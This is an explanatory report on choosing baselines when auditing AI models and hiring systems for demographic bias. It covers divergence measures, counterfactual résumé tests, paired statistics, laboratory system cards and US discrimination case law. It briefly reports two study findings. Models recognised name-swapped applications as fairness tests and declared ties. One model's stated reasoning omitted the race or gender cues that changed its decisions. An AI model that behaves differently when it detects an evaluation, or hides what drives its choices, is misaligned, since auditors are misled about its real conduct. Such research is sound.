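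The other premise is that the measured gap is close to the one that matters. A finite number of characters must represent everything the model would produce, the available statistics must represent the population in question, and the chosen target must represent the best one that anyone could justify. Generating more characters would help only with the first. Zheng and colleagues say that they have not examined every possible target, so they report distances and do not call a model unfair.

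### Measuring the distance

The difference between two percentages is enough to compare the shares of women and men. For traits with many categories, such as religion, Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no category in common.

To calculate it, an evaluator averages the two sets of shares to find a midpoint, then measures how far each set is from that midpoint. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the output and the baseline, and mᵢ is halfway between them, the divergence is

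½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Suppose every CEO a model invents is a woman and the baseline is an even split. The midpoint between the two distributions is 75% women and 25% men. The first sum compares the model's output with the midpoint and is log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), or 0.415, because men have no share of the output and add nothing. The second compares the baseline with the midpoint and is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or 0.208. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.31.

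Applying the same calculation to the real figures for CEOs gives these results.

| Women among the invented CEOs | Divergence from the workforce (33.0%) | Divergence from residents (49.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 77% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Measured against the resident population, an all-male set of invented CEOs is as far off as an all-female set, but measured against actual CEOs, the all-female set scores more than twice as badly. An evaluator who chooses the workforce baseline therefore treats leaving out women as a smaller error than leaving out men.

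Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench from their four decisions. Six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, each wrote 8,640 stories and character sketches about people in six jobs and 12 countries or regions. The main scores cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but not gender. The average divergence from the resident targets ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. If the models had matched the targets exactly, chance would have produced scores of at most about 0.033.

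The researchers then replaced the resident targets with equal shares and scored the same texts again. This caused large changes in individual cells, each covering one trait for one job, place and type of text, but increases and decreases mostly cancelled out in the overall average. GPT-5.6's overall score fell only from 0.561 to 0.493, while its cell scores changed by an average of 0.355 in either direction. Across the six models, the average cell change ranged from 0.279 to 0.355.

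The researchers also checked whether each cell fell within tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under each baseline. Depending on the model and the tolerance, between 12.8% and 40.0% of cells passed under one baseline and failed under the other.

For all six models, the best fit was a blend about 60% to 70% of the way from the resident targets to equal shares. Nobody had proposed that blend as a fair target. An evaluator who chose a baseline by how well it fit the output would be judging the models against a standard derived from that same output.

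The main scores come from prompts that told the models to state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Without that instruction, models rarely mentioned the last three. The instruction may well have affected the answers. Scores for sexual orientation ranged from 0.776 to 0.933, and since at least 94% of the target population is straight in every country with data, the highest scores are possible only if straight characters hardly appeared. The scores therefore reflect what models write when told to specify these traits, which may differ from what they write in an ordinary story.

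### Residents or workers

The argument for residents depends heavily on the second decision. The phrase "a CEO in the United States" names both a job and a place. Zheng and colleagues use the place to determine whose representation counts and the job only to describe the character. They acknowledge that the wording does not require this reading and that they assume it. Someone who read the phrase as "one of the people who run American companies" would choose the workforce as the baseline and could answer the other questions just as well.

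Zheng and colleagues object to using the workforce as a baseline because its makeup results from education, barriers to promotion, discrimination and other causes, and no one can tell from the figures which of these are acceptable. They are right, but resident figures have a similar problem, since borders and immigration rules affect who lives in a country. Zheng and colleagues accept this. They argue for the resident baseline on the grounds that the prompt is about the country's public, not that residents have a fairer history.

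It is also unclear who benefits from a resident target. An invented female CEO does not give any woman a job, so any benefit must go to people who read the stories or see the pictures. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't see anyone like themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine entering it. If that is the reason for the target, the relevant population is the audience, and residents are only a rough substitute for it. The resident figures also include children, who may differ from adults in religion or ethnicity.

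The case for matching real workforce figures is strongest when people use invented characters as evidence. A design team might test scheduling software on a hundred invented nurses. If half of them were men, the team would be designing for a group unlike its customers. Accuracy can also prevent false comfort, because pictures in which women run half of all companies suggest that women are no longer underrepresented in those jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues mention "diversity washing", in which an organisation presents itself as more inclusive than its real numbers show.

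The choice between the two baselines matters most for individual jobs. Zheng and colleagues scored the gender of characters in US stories against both. Switching from residents to workers raised the models' average divergence by 0.03 to 0.06, but it changed the score for a typical job by 0.14 to 0.17. The switch lowered the divergence for an all-female set of nurses and raised it for an all-female set of engineers.

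A third possible baseline is the group of people qualified to do the job, which corresponds to availability in hiring. Zheng and colleagues say that this choice would need its own justification.

Their framework gives good reasons for stating the purpose of any of these choices, but weaker reasons for making residents the default. Residents are a reasonable baseline for fiction, where a character can be anyone, but workers are a better one when readers will treat the output as information about a job. Many prompts don't show which the user wants, and in those cases an auditor should report both comparisons.

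### Why equal shares depend on the list

Equal shares carry no trace of past hiring and need no population data, which makes them convenient when no relevant count exists. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five image generators with 3,217 prompts, many of them about everyday activities, places and objects. Official statistics don't cover some of these subjects, such as how many women stand in car parks. The paper classed a prompt as male-dominated if women appeared in 30% or fewer of the images, and as female-dominated if they appeared in at least 70%. In the images, women made up about 3% of the people mowing lawns and 88% of those caring for babies.

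The choice between equal shares and resident population shares as the baseline matters much more for religion and ethnicity than for gender, because most populations are split almost evenly by gender. AP-Bench uses seven religious categories for Egypt, so under equal shares, 14.3% of Egyptian characters would be Muslim and 14.3% would be Hindu. Muslims are about 95% of Egypt's population, and the Hindu share rounds to zero.

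A group's equal share also depends on how many categories the list contains. The ethnic group lists that Zheng and colleagues took from national censuses show how much this can matter.

| Place | Categories in the list | Categories for people of Asian origin | Their combined equal share | Their share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 4 | 1 | 25% | 2.8% |
| England and Wales | 5 | 1 | 20% | 9.3% |
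| United States | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| Canada | 13 | 7 | 53.8% | 17.4% |

Canada's list has separate categories for Chinese, Filipino, Korean and other groups. If its statisticians merged the seven Asian categories into one, the list would shrink to seven categories and the combined equal share would fall from 53.8% to 14.3%. The resident share would stay at 17.4%, because merging the categories doesn't change the total number of people in them.

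Even in the CEO example, the baseline depends on the list of categories. With two genders, women's equal share is 50%. Adding a category for non-binary people would reduce it to 33.3%, almost exactly women's share of real CEO jobs. An evaluator who uses equal shares should therefore publish the list, say who drew it up, and recalculate the result with the most obvious categories merged or split.

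### No target, or the user's own

One argument against setting a target is that a novelist who asks for a CEO wants a character, not a sample of the population. An auditor can still describe the output without a target. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, reported the share of the most common group in each occupation. An auditor can also compare a model's output with its output under a neutral prompt.

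Such descriptions can show that a model gives nearly everyone the same character, but not how much variety would be enough. Even if the developer sets no target, the output isn't neutral, because the developer's choice of data and training still determines which characters most users see.

A minimum share for each group would be a compromise. An evaluator might require that women make up at least a fifth of the CEOs a model invents and leave the rest open. All six models in the opening example would pass, including any that produced no men, unless men had a minimum too. The evaluator would still have to justify the threshold and the list of groups.

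*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that processes requests before they reach an image generator and lets the user choose equal shares, official statistics or their own target as the baseline. If the user chooses statistics, a language model looks them up, gives its sources and rates its confidence. The system then splits the request into more specific prompts. For ten pictures with a target of 60% women, it would ask for six women and four men. It records the target, so anyone can later check how closely the pictures matched it.

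In tests on four image generators, the system shifted skin tones in the intended direction. But the researchers measured skin tone, while the official statistics are broken down by race or ethnicity, and people of one ethnicity can have very different skin tones. The researchers therefore calculated a distance from the target only when the target was a set of skin tones.

Nizam and Davis do not say which target is correct, and their system would apply a biased target just as it would a fair one. The system also needs a default target for users who don't choose one. In most of their tests, it used worldwide statistics where it could find them and equal shares of six skin types where it could not. A developer who adopted the system would still have to justify that default to every user who typed only "a doctor".

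## Comparing a model with itself

An auditor with no population figures can use the model's own behaviour as the baseline, by changing one detail of the input or swapping the model for another version and comparing the two outputs. In a counterfactual test, the auditor runs the same résumé or question twice with only the name or stated group changed. In a neutral-prompt test, the baseline is what the model produces when the prompt leaves out the word under study. In a version test, the baseline is the output of an earlier model, or of the same model before its developer tuned it.

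Economists ran counterfactual tests on human recruiters long before language models existed. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which adapted the method for language models.

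### Setting up a counterfactual test

The auditor first chooses a signal for the group. Auditors usually use names because they can change them without changing the rest of the application. Adding other signals makes the group clearer, but each one can also affect the result independently of the group.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, in details such as pronouns, and in added adjectives, for example "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. The researchers then gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns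 still had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the rest came from words such as "decisive".

A name can also signal more than the group. Some names suggest a richer or better-educated family, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that Hispanic names may suggest that someone was born abroad. First names go in and out of fashion, so comparing Dorothy with Jayden would test age as well as gender. The auditor can ask people to guess the age, education and income behind each name, and keep only names that match on all three. Using many names also helps, since a result from five names may reflect those particular names rather than the group.

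The model may also fail to detect the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in a sample of full profiles, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but 48% of the time for Native American versions. Finding no gap for Native American versions might only mean that the models failed to identify the group.

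Next, the auditor runs every application under both names. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

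### Calculating the paired difference

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applications through a screener, each once with a group A name and once with a group B name.

| Screener's decisions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Accepts both versions | 480 |
| Accepts only the group A version | 50 |
| Accepts only the group B version | 30 |
| Rejects both versions | 440 |

The screener accepts 53% of the group A versions and 51% of the group B versions. The paired difference is (50 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or two percentage points.

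McNemar's test uses only the 80 pairs with different decisions, because only those can reveal a preference. If the screener had none, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either group, so about 40 would favour group A. The standard deviation is √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5, so the actual count of 50 is 2.2 standard deviations above 40.

The auditor should also report how uncertain the two-point estimate is. If b and c are the numbers of pairs favouring each group and n is the total number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is

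√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here the standard error of the gap is 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 3.7 points. If the same acceptance rates had come from two separate sets of 1,000 applicants, the standard error would have been 2.2 points and the gap would have been consistent with chance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both versions of each application have the same qualifications.

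The impact ratio in this example is 0.96, far above the four-fifths threshold, although the screener changed its decision in 8% of pairs. Some of those changes may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Running each application twice under the same name would show how often that happens.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from 250 job advertisements, four pairs for each. If all four always gave the same result, the auditor would effectively have only 250 observations. The standard error would double to 1.8 points, and the gap would no longer be significant. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements, keeping each one's four pairs together.

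### What recent audits found

Early audits of language models contradicted each other. Lukk (2026) reports in *FairFund-Bench* that a 2024 study by Gaebler and colleagues found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities in employment evaluations, while Salinas and colleagues found the opposite on similar tasks with some of the same models.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, using 6,006 real job advertisements. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gap came from Llama-3.1-8B,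 a small model from Meta.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage reversed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model, and they did not test whether the training changes caused the reversal. They consider a gap in either direction unfair because it means that a name changed who got an interview.

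That study gave its models a short prompt and a tidy candidate profile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that more realistic details can change the result. They used real résumés from the information technology sector, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts contained little other context, four openly available models showed gaps of less than two percentage points.

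The researchers then added Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the four, rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

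Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signaled race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read the models' explanations without comparing the paired résumés would have missed the gap. The test was simpler than real hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description.

Newer models may show smaller disparities. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points out of five, below the researchers' threshold.

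They also found that a test can be too obvious. The models declared a tie every time they ranked, side by side, applications that differed only in name, hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties are therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical.

Lukk's study of 14 models had found a similar problem with requests for financial help. When the requests differed only in the name, the models divided $10,000 almost equally, with a racial disparity of $36. When other details varied too, the disparity was $121. Vohra and Ravikiran dealt with this by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names among them, so that each group appeared equally often at each level of quality. They also rotated the order of the applications. Being listed first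 improved a candidate's rank at least as much as any group difference they measured.

The disparity also depends on which output is compared. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Averages can also hide effects. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries and found that names affected evaluative language mainly in the most extreme summaries.

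An auditor should therefore test the employer's actual prompt, including the company description and the selection limit, and measure the output that recruiters will use. A model that passes with a short prompt may fail with the one the employer has written.

### Adding a version with no name

Comparing two names shows which one does better, but not whether the model penalised one or rewarded the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a third version of each résumé, with no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. A Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher when the résumé had a name of either kind. A comparison of men with women would miss both effects if the two named versions had equal scores.

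The choice of baseline also affects which groups a gap seems to help or hurt, even though the size of the gap stays the same. Suppose a screener scores an application 75 under a group A name and 70 under a group B name. If the group A version is the baseline, group B has a five-point penalty. If the average of the two scores is the baseline, group A has a 2.5-point bonus and group B has a 2.5-point penalty.

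*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* recommends the advantaged group as the baseline, arguing that an average could show a shift even when a system ignores group signals. This is wrong, because if a system ignores those signals, changing them can't change its score, whatever the auditor replaces them with. A better reason to use the advantaged group is that it addresses the complaint of a rejected applicant who wants to know whether someone from that group would have been accepted.

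### Emotions and generated faces

For image generators, a similar neutral version is a prompt that doesn't mention the detail under study. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used this baseline alongside world population figures. The researchers asked eight image generators, four Western and four Chinese, for portraits of a person. Each prompt named one of six emotions or, for the baseline, none. They collected 1,000 faces per prompt from each generator, 56,000 in all, and used software to estimate each face's gender, race and age.

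| Share of faces | World population | No emotion | "Happy" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50.3% | 57.6% | 57.7% | 95.4% |
| Black people | 16.9% | 8.0% | 19.2% | 13.1% |
| People under 40 | 62.7% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 40.7% |

The two baselines give different results for "happy". Adding the word barely changed the share of men, so the neutral-prompt baseline shows no problem, but that share was still about seven percentage points above the world figure. "Happy" more than doubled the share of Black faces, a large shift from the neutral prompt, but the increase brought them much closer to their share of the world's population.

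The two baselines also disagree about age in the "angry" faces. Adding "angry" to the prompt lowered the share of people under 40 by 51 points, the largest age change of any prompt. But it also brought the share closer to the world figure, from 29 points above it with no emotion specified to 22 points below.

The neutral prompt is the better baseline for testing whether the generators associate emotions with particular groups. An association between happiness and Black faces could be a stereotype even if it brings the racial makeup of the pictures closer to the world's. World figures are needed to test whether the pictures resemble the world's population, but those for race are rough. No global count exists, so the researchers assigned most countries' entire populations to a single racial group.

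A neutral prompt can also produce very skewed output. The 57.6% in the table is an average across generators that includes 97% men for Proteus and 5% for SANA. An emotion could raise Proteus's share of men by at most three points, so a small shift there might only mean that the baseline left no room for a larger one. The language of the prompt can matter too. Kolors, a Chinese generator, produced 46.2% women from the neutral English prompt and 0.3% from its Chinese translation, which also did not specify gender.

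### Earlier and unmodified versions

Version tests help a company decide whether to upgrade by showing what the change would do. They can also show whether a fix works. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in their models' internal activity that tracked race and gender, then neutralised them while the models ran. Gaps in interview rates fell from as much as 11 points in the unmodified models, which served as the baseline, to less than 2.5 points.

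That comparison was informative because the researchers also reported how far each version was from equal treatment. Reporting only the reduction can mislead readers. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.61 points in favour of Black names for GPT-4o-mini. A company that reported only the size of the gap could claim a 71% reduction without mentioning that the bias had changed direction.

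### What the laboratories compare their models with

AI companies usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model, with each major release. The bias tests in these cards and in related company reports use several baselines.

| Company and test | Baseline | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, political even-handedness | The model's answer to the opposing political side | Opposing views should get equally good treatment |
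| OpenAI, political bias in GPT-5 | A written rulebook and earlier models | Bias undermines trust |
| Anthropic, bias and integrity in Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | None in the summary of results |
| OpenAI, general safety of GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models | To show relative performance |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls for "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" on both sides. The test resembles a résumé audit, but it changes the political position instead of the name. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*.

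The résumé analogy is imperfect because two political claims may not have equally good evidence behind them, whereas two copies of a résumé have equal merit by design. A model could also score well by giving both sides equally poor answers, so it helps that Anthropic reported refusals separately. The choice of grader can also affect the scores. Anthropic used one of its own models, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed although one answer had not engaged with the request.

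OpenAI tested GPT-5 with 500 prompts and measured the answers against its Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. A rulebook can make the target explicit, but OpenAI is being tested against rules it wrote itself. Fox News wrote that OpenAI also reported less bias in GPT-5 than in previous versions.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 combine such tests with version comparisons. A June card has separate sections on political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in which a model answers questions about people from different groups. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the model should reply that nobody can tell, so the baseline is an answer key. Anthropic described the bias and integrity results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as similar to those of "our previous models". In September,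 it described the Mythos 5.1 safety results, which include bias and integrity, as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Readers can learn from these summaries whether a model changed, but not whether its predecessor was fair.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the limits of its version baseline more fully. It warns against comparing the new scores directly with those in older cards, because OpenAI's tests and graders change. OpenAI also built some of the tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. That is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it puts the older models at a disadvantage, so part of a new model's lead may come from the choice of questions.

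In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prescribe what fair outcomes are for a model with so many uses, but that it is possible to specify the process its provider should follow. Explaining the choice of baseline would be an easy part of that process.

### What equal treatment leaves out

A model can treat paired inputs identically and still apply a requirement that excludes far more people from one group. In *Dothard*, Dianne Rawlinson challenged Alabama's rules for prison guards after she was rejected for not meeting a weight requirement. If she had applied again under a man's name, she would have failed the requirement again, and the paired difference would have been zero.

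Software can have the same effect by applying requirements that look like merit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested its method on public data about incomes and criminal risk scores. When it corrected the decisions that group signals had changed, the impact ratio rose substantially but did not reach parity, because the remaining details, such as education and working hours, also differed between groups.

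Defenders of these baselines reply that such comparisons isolate what the model adds. The employer can't attribute a difference between paired outputs to the applicants, and the developer knows where to look for the fault. This reply is strong when the claim is about how the model responds to a name. It doesn't address harm from a rule the model applies to everyone, or a skew already present in the neutral prompt or the older model.

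An auditor can use both kinds of baseline to examine the "angry" faces. The share of men was 45 percentage points above the world baseline. About seven of those points were present when the prompt named no emotion, and the word "angry" added the other 38. If the developer removed only the effect of the word, the generators would still produce too many men by the world baseline, and the average would still hide the opposite skews of Proteus and SANA.

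## Testing the finding under rival baselines and writing the justification

The "angry" faces included too many men whether an auditor compared them with the world's population or with the neutral prompt. The screener's shortlist is a harder case. It has 11 people from group B, which is 2.25 standard deviations below the 20 expected from the group's share of the qualified workforce. But that share, 20%, is an estimate, and another auditor could reasonably have arrived at 18%. Before publishing the finding, the auditor should check whether it still holds at 18%.

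### Finding the switching value

An auditor could try several baselines and see what happens, but it is more useful to work backwards to the switching value, as in the *Hazelwood* example. Suppose a system selects n people, k of them from the group, and the auditor sets the threshold at z standard deviations. The verdict changes at the share p where the shortfall exactly equals the threshold:

np − k = z × √(n × p × (1 − p))

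Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, with these solutions:

p = (2k + z² ± z × √(z² + 4k(1 − k ÷ n))) ÷ (2(n + z²))

For 11 people out of 100 and a threshold of two standard deviations, the solutions are 18.8% and 6.2%. If the baseline is above 18.8%, the shortlist has too few members of group B. If it is below 6.2%, the shortlist has too many. Anywhere in between, chance could plausibly explain the gap. (Statisticians often use 1.96 instead of 2, which puts the upper value at about 18.6%.)

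The estimate of 20% is just above the switching value. In *Hazelwood* the two sides disputed whether the baseline was 5.7% or 15.4%, but here a difference of one or two percentage points would be enough to change the finding.

The 20% also combines several estimates, and the auditor can calculate a switching value for each while holding the others constant.

| Estimate | Figure used | Figure at which the finding disappears |
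|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of qualified workers outside the company | 22% | 20.4% |
| Group B's share of the employees it could promote | 14% | 9.3% |
| Share of these jobs the employer fills from outside | 75% | 60% |
| Share of the outside workers who live in the city neighbourhoods | 20% | 17.4% |

The second estimate would have to be wrong by a third to matter, so the auditor needn't spend long on it. The first and last estimates matter much more. The commuting data used earlier lowered the outside figure to 19% and the baseline to 17.75%, so one defensible change to the map removes the finding.

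Even without the finding, the employer may still have treated group B unfairly. The shortlist has almost seven fewer people from group B than the new baseline implies, and 11% is only 62% of 17.75%, which would fail the 80% rule that federal contractors could use. The auditor should report a large gap that might be due to chance, and look for more decisions to test. If the employer were ten times as large and the percentages stayed the same, the switching value would drop to 13.1%, and the finding would hold at 17.75%.

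Only baselines that fit the same claim count as rivals, so the rivals to the 20% baseline are other estimates of who was qualified and within reach. Of the other baselines in the original example, residents (30%) and an even split (50%) are above the switching value, and applicants (12%) are below it. An auditor who wrote that "three of four baselines show a disparity" would be combining answers to four different questions.

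### Error in the baseline itself

The standard deviation formula treats the baseline as exact, although most baselines come from surveys. The Census Bureau's occupation tables rely on a sample of households, and the bureau publishes a margin of error at the 90% confidence level. Dividing that margin by 1.645 gives the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true value because of sampling.

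Suppose the 22% has a margin of 3.4 percentage points, and so a standard error of about 2.07. The outside figure has a weight of 75%, so it adds an error of 1.55 points to the baseline, or 1.55 people on a shortlist of 100. Independent errors combine as squares:

√(4² + 1.55²) = 4.3

The shortfall of nine people is now 2.1 standard deviations instead of 2.25. The finding holds, but barely.

This error matters more as the number of decisions grows, because chance variation in the count grows only with the square root of that number, while the effect of a baseline error grows in direct proportion to it. For the employer ten times as large, the shortfall would be 4.5 standard deviations instead of the 7.1 calculated earlier. The figure could never exceed about 5.8, however many people the employer shortlisted.

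Old data can push the baseline in either direction. The most recent edition of the occupation tables covers 2014 to 2018, so its midpoint is ten years ago. Suppose group B's share was 18% in the 2006 to 2010 edition and 22% in the latest, a rise of half a percentage point a year. If the trend continued, the share would now be 27%, availability would be 23.75%, and the shortlist would be 3.0 standard deviations short. The old figure would then have made the employer look better than it should. But nobody knows whether the trend continued, so the auditor should report both results.

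Job titles cause a different kind of error because the auditor has to match the employer's job to a census occupation. Suppose the job falls between two occupations, and group B's share is 22% in one and 18% in the other. Choosing the second gives a baseline of 17% and a shortfall of 1.6 standard deviations. No margin of error accounts for this choice, so the auditor should match the job to an occupation by its duties before looking up either share.

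The auditor must also classify people the same way on both sides of the comparison. People answering a census choose their own race, but a recruiter may have guessed an applicant's. In its 2000 rules, OFCCP called self-identification the most reliable method and also accepted visual observation, though it said this might not always be reliable. It also recognised that some applicants refuse to answer. If five people on the shortlist left the question blank, group B's true count could be anywhere from 11 to 16, and the shortfall could be anywhere from 2.25 to 1.0 standard deviations.

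Invented people are harder to match to official categories. Zheng and colleagues had to compare the gender stated in a text with official figures for sex. They found usable figures for religion in 11 of their 12 places, for sexual orientation in six and for race or ethnicity in only five. They also reported how many characters had a label that matched an official category. In the worst case, only one of 30 characters did (about 3%), which is too few for a meaningful percentage.

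### When a model can produce unlimited outputs

An employer makes a limited number of hiring decisions, but an auditor can usually ask a text generator for another thousand characters at little cost. This undermines the significance test. When a group's expected share is near 50%, the smallest gap that reaches two standard deviations is

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n) = 1 ÷ √n

| Outputs | Smallest gap that reaches two standard deviations |
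|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points |

The number of outputs an auditor generates can determine the verdict. Hardly any model will match a baseline to a tenth of a point, so an auditor who wants a significant disparity can get one by generating more outputs, while one who wants a clean result can stop at 100.

Vining, McPhillips and Boardman, in *Use of Statistical Evidence in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, identify two central issues for comparisons of this kind: whether the comparison is appropriate and whether the gap is "practically significant". Because an auditor can generate unlimited outputs, practical significance has to serve the purpose that the significance test serves for an employer's records. The auditor must decide how large a gap matters before generating any outputs.

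Suppose an auditor uses the resident figure of 49.8% women as the baseline for CEOs in the United States and decides that a gap of up to five percentage points is acceptable. A model produces 52% women in 10,000 outputs. The gap is 4.4 standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the model passes, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 53%, entirely within the acceptable range of 44.8% to 54.8%. If part of the interval fell outside the range, the auditor would need more outputs before deciding, which is a legitimate reason to generate them.

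The five-point tolerance doesn't come from a formula. A tolerance smaller than the baseline's margin of error would make little sense. Above that minimum, a tighter tolerance is easier to defend where the output affects people directly. It also helps to say what the tolerance means in practice. Five points is one extra woman in every 20 characters, which most readers wouldn't notice.

Generating more outputs from one prompt also reveals nothing about other wordings. Suppose an auditor tries 20 ways of asking for a CEO, and the share of women varies between them with a standard deviation of six percentage points. The standard error of the average across wordings is then about 6 ÷ √20, or 1.3 points, even if the auditor generates a million CEOs from each wording. To reduce that error, the auditor should add wordings before generating more outputs from each.

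### Must a critic offer a better baseline?

Someone who dislikes a finding can nearly always point to something the comparison left out. American courts have had to decide how much weight to give such omissions, mostly in cases that used regression, which estimates the gap between groups after adjusting for other differences. Each adjustment narrows the comparison to more similar people, so a dispute over a missing variable is also about which baseline to use.

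The leading case concerned North Carolina's agricultural extension service, which ran separate branches for Black and white employees until 1965 and paid the Black employees less. The US government's expert compared employees with the same job title, education and tenure, and found that Black employees earned $331 less in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The lower courts rejected the analysis because it omitted other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

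In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the whole Court adopted Justice Brennan's reasoning that the lower courts were wrong to reject the regression analysis. Omitting a variable normally affects how persuasive an analysis is, "not its admissibility". He allowed that some analyses might be too incomplete to admit at all, but the one in this case included the major factors.

The evidence also suggested that the missing factors could not explain the gap. A factor can explain a pay gap only if it differs between the groups, and according to the government, Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed least to salaries. The employer's own expert found a gap of $384 for 1975. Adding performance rankings raised it to $475, though that version was missing a fifth of the data. Brennan observed that the employer had listed many factors that affect pay without trying to show that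 accounting for them would remove the disparity.

Appeals courts then disagreed about how much a critic has to prove. Judge Ferguson (1989), in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. General Telephone Company of Northwest, Inc*, set a demanding standard. The telephone company had argued that the EEOC's figures ignored differences in the jobs men and women wanted. The Ninth Circuit, following rulings from three other circuits, required the company to produce credible evidence that correcting this flaw would also remove the disparity.

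It also recognised an exception for omissions so central that pointing them out is enough. In an earlier case about university staff in Oregon, the analysis omitted the quality of professors' teaching and research.

The Seventh Circuit had required less of employers. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company*, Judge Wood (1988) wrote that Sears could use managers' testimony and surveys to attack the assumptions behind the EEOC's statistics, without offering better statistics of its own, because the EEOC always had the burden of proving discrimination. Ferguson expressly rejected this approach, agreeing with the dissenting judge that it placed too heavy a burden on plaintiffs.

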